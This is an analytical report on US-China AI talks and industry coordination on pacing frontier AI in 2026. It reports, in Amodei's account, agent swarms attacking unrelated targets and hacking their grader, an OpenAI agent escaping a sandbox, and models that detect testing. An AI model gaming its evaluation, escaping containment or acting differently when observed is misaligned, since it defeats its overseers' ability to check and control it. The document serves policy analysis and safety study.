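Bessent returned to the subject around 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York body that promotes contact between the two countries. He said that the United States had begun "important work" by establishing the dialogue, and that the two governments were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He argued that they should show how two major countries could combine competition with responsible leadership. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes the speech. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that Bessent expected the American agenda to include checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, neither of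 which China's public summary listed.

Checks before release would be the more important of the two. If each country tested its companies' models because the other did, the two countries would be coordinating on safety, and outsiders could see some of it. But one side only expects to raise the subject, which is still several steps away from an agreement.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, a threshold for alerts or who would staff the channel. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. There is no known public record of a separate session.

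Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. It was their third meeting of the year, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the Chinese account of the meeting describes no mechanism for doing so (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

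On 20 November Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the two governments put that in writing, it would go well beyond the Lima agreement, because it would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. So far it rests on one official's summary, which is imprecise. Requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions" would rule out an air-defence gun that fires by itself, but a rule limited to "major military actions" might not.

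Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three issued a joint declaration. They pledged to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the text would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The AI talks have followed much the same pattern.

American specialists had asked for little more than this. At a Brookings event in October, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested that the two sides begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped the November talks would become a regular dialogue and give the governments a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders. He thought technical exchanges, for instance on how to test a model that behaves differently when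 it detects that it is being tested, could improve safety without binding anyone. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that negotiators would need. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports all three views. The autumn produced the promise of a channel but no sign of the regular dialogue Sheehan hoped for.

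### The competing acts of the same months

On 16 October, three weeks after Xi's state visit, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use one through a website or an app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance.

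The ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, and the draft would give Beijing a legal way to stop a dangerous model from leaving China. But a government that cared only about staying competitive could have written much the same list, and the Americans had no part in writing it.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them and were "probably many years behind" in making their own chips.

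Some chips still reach China despite American export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. Smuggling matters to any future agreement because it sets a precedent for hiding compute and gives American officials a reason to doubt Chinese declarations of how much compute China has.

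AI models have also become a source of friction. In a White House memo before the Beijing summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). By September each side suspected the other of using AI safety as a trick. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" that would help China win, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering designed to help the United States. Both sides softened their tone within weeks, before the state visit, which suggests that officials can drop such accusations when they want a deal.

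These competing acts don't invalidate the talks, since Washington and Moscow also built missiles throughout the START negotiations. But each act had a date, a responsible ministry and consequences for companies, while by early December the safety talks had produced only two names for a dialogue and a channel that nobody was known to have tested.

### Unequal compute

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

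The fourteen-to-one gap is between two sites, not between the two countries. Epoch AI's earlier survey of known AI supercomputers, in 2025, put the United States' share of total capacity at about three quarters and China's at about 15 per cent, a gap of five to one. Either ratio would make a limit on compute hard to negotiate, because every simple formula favours one side.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 7. A freeze would preserve the American lead of about 14 to 1, and Beijing would see it as a demand to stay behind for good. An equal cap of 50 would make the United States switch off half its capacity while China expanded sevenfold. An equal cap of 200 would require no cuts at signing, but the Americans would reach it first, so for years it would constrain only the United States. If both agreed to grow at the same percentage rate, the absolute gap would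 widen every year.

Both an equal cap and a freeze raise Fearon's commitment problem again. Under an equal cap, China would gain strength throughout the agreement, and the United States would have to trust it not to leave once it caught up. Under a freeze, the United States could still break out of the agreement, with far more chips in reserve. *The IAEA Solution* finds that a bargain between a leader and a laggard holds only when the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow, and the fourteen-to-one gap in compute may be too wide.

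By another measure the gap may be too narrow. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 per cent below their American rivals on benchmarks, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Both estimates can be right. Chinese developers use their chips efficiently and learn from published research, and American officials say they also copy American models. Companies whose models have similar test scores can also differ greatly in how many users they can serve or how many AI agents they can set to work on research.

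How officials measure the American lead over China affects what limits they will accept. An American official who looks at data centres might conclude that the United States could slow down for a year and still be ahead, while one who looks at benchmarks will fear that a pause of a few months would give China the lead. Bessent seems to hold both views, since he says that China is many years behind in chips and that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Because China is short of chips, Beijing would find a limit on American compute attractive and a limit on its own hard to accept, at least until Huawei catches up.

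### The unofficial talks

Experts from the two countries began meeting years before their governments did. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run talks on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed those meetings in January 2024.

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene. Participants met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, which included copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own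 and deceiving their makers. In Venice they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to create authorities that could detect and respond to incidents.

These are among the clearest joint texts by Chinese and Western experts, and they are much more precise than anything the two governments have signed. The signatories could be precise because they weren't committing any government or company to anything.

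The timing suggests that the unofficial talks may have influenced official policy, but the evidence is weak. Two months after the Beijing statement, ministers in Seoul named self-copying, deception and help with weapons as severe risks, though China was not a party to that text. In June 2024 Xi wrote Yao a letter praising his work, and a month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. The incident channel of 2026 resembles what the scientists had asked for in Venice. Contact with leaders and similarities between proposals and policy don't establish influence, because officials had other sources for all of these ideas. The Lima statement is the favourite example of what unofficial talks can achieve, but Schmidt's commission had already recommended almost the same promise in 2021.

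The unofficial talks probably did more to prepare people than to draft policy. Some Chinese counterparts already understood loss of control over AI when Bessent's officials needed them. Chan, who took part in the October event at Brookings, still thought the official talks mattered most, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

### Limits, or time to catch up?

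There is a reasonable argument that Beijing wants limits on AI. China's ruling party depends on control, so it has obvious reasons to fear a technology that might escape it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that disorderly competition between countries would make AI a foreseeable danger. Xi asked for cooperation on AI risks in July, September and November 2026, addressing audiences that included poorer countries and Trump. Since 2023 Chinese companies have also had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, which slows them down.

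Sceptics reply that any country in second place would talk this way. The security assessments mostly concern political content. China's complaint in Geneva was about American restrictions, and it still aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Xi has never named a limit that China would accept on its own models or data centres. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, therefore favours targeted dialogue combined with "maximum pressure". The Soviet precedent supports some suspicion, because Stalin approved a proposal for international control of atomic energy while his own bomb programme continued at full speed.

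The most likely explanation may be that Chinese officials want both safety and time to catch up. A country that is behind has reason to ask the leader to slow down whether or not it fears uncontrolled AI. The two motives would lead to different behavior only if someone offered a limit that also bound China, such as equal testing before release with outside observers. A government that wanted safety would at least bargain over the details, whereas one that wanted time would look for reasons to wait. Nobody has made such an offer, so China's motives can't be determined from the record.

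The United States has also given China reasons for doubt. It hasn't named a limit on itself, and Bessent implied in May that it talks because it is ahead. Trump's government has tightened chip controls days before a summit, but it has also allowed chip sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues noted that the sales are odd if the two countries are racing, though the controls would be odd without a race. Amodei, who has made the most prominent American call for cooperation, also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

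A Chinese negotiator would also have to consider how long an American promise would last. Biden's dialogue ended with his presidency, and the rules on the H20 changed twice in four months of 2025. The present dialogue grew out of the trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. So far the two governments have held official talks on AI only while relations were improving, so it is not yet known whether they would keep talking through a serious dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

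## What the companies have agreed with one another

Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters around San Francisco Bay, and their leaders know one another, which should make coordination easier for them than for Washington and Beijing. Musk helped found OpenAI, and Amodei worked there before leaving with several colleagues to start Anthropic. But this familiarity may have made coordination harder. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to a race-like contest to build ever more powerful models.

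### A partnership and a promise to step aside

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Apple joined in January 2017, and Amodei, then at OpenAI, took one of the board seats for people from outside the founding companies. The partnership publishes voluntary guidance on matters such as labelling AI-generated video and releasing powerful models safely, and it launched a public database of AI incidents. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes. Baidu, which joined in 2018 as the first Chinese member, also left in 2020.

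In April 2018, while it was still a nonprofit, OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, preserves the Charter's wording.

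In Armstrong's model this would bring enmity close to zero, because a company that is happy to see a careful rival win has no reason to neglect safety. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has never publicly invoked the clause. The nearest equivalent came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and, according to later testimony by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, discussed a merger with Anthropic. The merger did not happen, and Altman returned within days.

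It isn't clear that the promise still stands. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure as a business, lists it as surviving the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter. But the promise is missing from OpenAI's new principles, which Altman (2026) published in April as *Our principles*. He expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

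In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that stresses safety, was winning the AI race by that autumn. OpenAI isn't known to have considered whether this met the Charter's conditions.

### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members compare methods of testing for dangerous abilities, publish technical reports and support a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses that let people get round a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse or attack models, and worrying new capabilities. If one company discovers a trick that makes its model give advice on nerve agents,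 it can warn the others to check their own models.

A company that fixes its safeguards after such a warning is changing its behavior because of what a rival did, so the arrangement probably produces some coordination. Outsiders can't tell how much, since the warnings are confidential. Companies also give up fairly little by sharing them. A disaster at one company would make customers and regulators angry at all of them, which is the shared downside that Askell and colleagues describe. To coordinate the pace of development, rivals would need to tell each other their training plans and release dates, which the agreement doesn't cover.

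In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers, and both published their results in August. Anthropic's researchers found that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude, Anthropic's model, to help simulated users with requests about drugs or biological weapons. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude made few errors in one test of factual accuracy because it refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and got more wrong.

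Each company let its main competitor publish unflattering findings about its products, and neither would have done so alone. The exercise went ahead even though Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude that summer, alleging a breach of its terms of service. Anthropic said that access for safety testing would continue. The exercise couldn't prevent the release of any model it tested, because the models were already on sale.

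### Letters that asked for a little or a lot

People in and around the industry have set out what they want in several public statements. The most demanding statements had the fewest signatories with the power to carry them out.

| Statement | Request | Leaders of top developers who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, pause letter | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Musk, whose new company had no model yet | No pause |
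| May 2023, extinction statement | Treat the risk as a global priority | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | More attention from governments |
| October 2025, superintelligence statement | Prohibit it for now | None | No prohibition |
| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for tools to pace automated AI research | Amodei, with chief scientists from OpenAI and Meta | The September statements on slowing down |

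More than 30,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, including Bengio, Russell and Harari. They wanted all the main developers to pause in a way outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose a pause if the companies didn't act quickly. Musk signed the same month he incorporated xAI, his own AI company. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, but said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

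No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months, so someone watching only the releases might have thought the industry had paused.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and several Chinese scientists. The statement is the clearest evidence that the leaders of these companies acknowledge the danger, but it did not commit them to any action.

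In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Well over 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Andrew Yao, Prince Harry and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. A few employees of AI companies signed, but the chief executives did not.

### The employees' request

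When *Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the companies had signed it, and the list later grew to 1,171. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI that does AI research by itself could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

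The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, as Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but they weren't asking anybody to do so yet. This was less than the 2023 letter asked for, but these signatories were better placed to act on it. They included Amodei, the OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, the Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

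John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In a stag hunt, such knowledge can be enough to change what the players do. Schulman also hoped that the companies would start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

### Nine hours in September

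Altman told Fortune on 11 September that the industry had to put egos and competition aside, and he suggested that a joint plan might come soon (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 12 September 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that week that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Some private preparation therefore preceded the seemingly spontaneous chain of endorsements on 12 September.

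The chain began with Amodei's essay, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the responses.

| Eastern time | Leader | Words | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Training continues; democracies slow by no more than their lead over China |
| About 11 a.m. | Musk, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | "Dario is right" | None given |
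| 12.30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Welcomed federal standards, but saw no need to wait for them |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | Details left open |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the OpenAI breakout. In his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same flaws and greater abilities could take over the whole internet.

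His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside specialists, such as those at the testing nonprofit METR, the access of an employee. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
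3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the possible agreements that Amodei ranks by difficulty for the third step. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

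Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes that now even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Only the first step led quickly to a matching promise. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit, a small but real case of one rival changing its plans because another had. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Amodei now wanted them written into law, along with risk assessments, audits, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing. The joint plan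 that Altman had hinted at did not become a pact among the companies, though several of them signed the White House accord later in September.

### A limit made of numbers

None of the four leaders had explained how to measure the pace. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to do so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's figures, which the company had kept private.

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It gives every possible token a probability. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*. A probability of 50 per cent costs 0.69, and a probability of 25 per cent costs 1.39. The average penalty over a long text that the model hasn't seen before is the loss, and

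perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code as the test text because it can keep that code out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports several of the scores. The perplexities below are calculated with the formula.

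| OpenAI's models | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.5 | o1 added step-by-step reasoning |
| Models around the next milestone | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached when Pachocki wrote | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in that last range, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to check, partly because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning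 for signs of bad behaviour.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this a company position in *People must remain in control of the future*, which supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, identifies two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. They didn't say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what the penalty would be for crossing it.

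In return, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might be more dangerous.

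OpenAI's own models support the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the index that Anthropic uses to compare capabilities, as The Rupture Brief points out. The whole difference comes from training after the pretraining stage. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, notes that the scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly a flaw in the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it.)

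Different companies' scores also aren't directly comparable, because each company tests on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well and each has a total penalty of 90, the model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 120 has a loss of 0.75. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If losses per token were compared without adjusting for this, Anthropic's models would look much closer to any limit than they are.

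Anthropic thus had a commercial reason to object, but this doesn't make Kaplan wrong. A simple remedy for the token problem is to divide the penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens. All the companies would then need to test on the same text, and somebody they all trusted would have to keep that text out of their training data. It is harder to see how a limit on pretraining could cover the gains from reinforcement learning, so Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover them.

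Engineers at two rival companies were at least now arguing about what a limit should measure, using figures that each company would normally have hidden from the other. Kaplan published his curve because Pachocki had published one, and he wrote that he was "responding in kind". The exchange did not delay development at either company.

### Did anyone slow down?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol about a week later. The releases alone do not establish hypocrisy.

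A model that goes on sale in November may have finished most of its training before September, so its release date reflects earlier decisions. Amodei's version of pacing also permits releases, as long as companies take enough time over safety. A company slows down if it goes slower than it otherwise would have. If AI that helps build AI would have doubled a company's speed, but the company limited the increase to 50%, it has slowed down substantially even though outsiders see it accelerate. A company could also stop releasing models and continue developing them at full speed in private, as the quiet six months of 2023 suggest.

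Better evidence would come from inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also published a snapshot of its own figures and said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. The figures therefore offer a rough test of coordination, if Anthropic keeps publishing them and the embedded evaluators confirm them.

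The other clue is that OpenAI's perplexity scores improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model, and concludes that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. But most of that training could have happened before the September statements.

According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost". One of its AI agents had got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running models safely. If the account is accurate, OpenAI gave up more by holding back than any other leading developer has so far in 2026. But it was responding to its own accident, and no rival is known to have paused in return or promised to, so the episode shows that a company can stop alone for a while, which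 is different from pacing.

### Publicity, protection or a trap

Sceptics attribute the events of September to self-interest, since a slower race suits the companies in front. Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous. But he points out that Amodei's company was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks why the industry should police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that protect established companies from competitors.

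The timing also fits this reading. Elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

But the theory that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead explains Amodei's essay better than it explains the replies. Altman's and Musk's companies trailed Anthropic and had little to gain from preserving that order, unless they hoped that new rules would mainly burden smaller firms. OpenAI also told its competitors how well its unreleased models predict text, which a company looking only for publicity would not need to do. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and hoped that other companies would do the same.

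The charitable reading is that each company would stop if the others did, but fears the consequences of stopping alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beneath the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules the cautious companies get left behind. The January remarks by Hassabis and Amodei about a pause that bound everyone also fit this reading. OpenAI's complaint about what it lost by pausing in September fits too, since a company that lost nothing by stopping alone would not need an agreement.

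The trap explains why no company stops by itself for long. It doesn't explain as well why four companies whose leaders had all publicly endorsed slower development still had no first limit, date or shared test twelve weeks later. Competition law accounts for part of the delay, but Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an exemption from it before acting on safety. Twelve weeks is also short by the standards of arms control. In stag hunt terms, the September statements should have made each company more confident that the others would hold back. Either they didn't do so enough, perhaps because such statements are easy to make and nobody could check them, or some of the companies would still rather race.

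A company can also be both sincere and self-interested, as DuPont was when it supported limits on CFCs that would bind its competitors too. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In the same November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta has been less involved. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the July statement. Zhao warned there of "unprecedented social and safety risks". But they signed personally, which doesn't commit Meta, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement officially. Meta also wasn't among the four companies whose leaders backed slower development on 12 September.

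In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models for dangers and to be more open about safety, but they did not promise to slow down. In September 2026, according to Berkowitz, nobody in China was having similar doubts about the pace of development.

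American companies gave Chinese companies little reason to join. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and his third leaves China to governments, so DeepSeek would have had nothing to sign. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. By his reasoning, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which may be only months if test scores are the right measure.

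## What companies promised governments, and whether they kept it

The leading AI companies have been more willing to make promises to governments than to one another. They signed four main sets of promises between July 2023 and September 2026. These can still help rivals coordinate. If five competitors all tell the White House that they will test their models for dangers, each has some reason to expect the others to take on the same burden. But this works only if the companies keep their promises and can tell whether the others do.

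### Four sets of promises

| Promises | Signatories | Main requirement | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test, secure and report on new models | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Nobody | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | About two dozen at first | Assess and reduce severe risks | European Commission | Fines under the AI Act |
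| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Controls, safety teams, auditors, board oversight | Auditors whom the companies hire | None |

President Biden's White House obtained the first set of eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had signed too. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made sound and images, report on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems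 such as cancer. The commitments were to last until laws on the same subjects came into force.

The companies at the Seoul summit made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model, though each company chooses its own thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea, as well as the big American developers.

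Unlike the other three, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is backed by law. The AI Act obliges companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The code describes one way of doing this. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but has to show the European Commission in some other way that it does. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the Commission's power to impose them on model developers was due to begin in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

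Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems in ways nobody intended.
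2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives everybody's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

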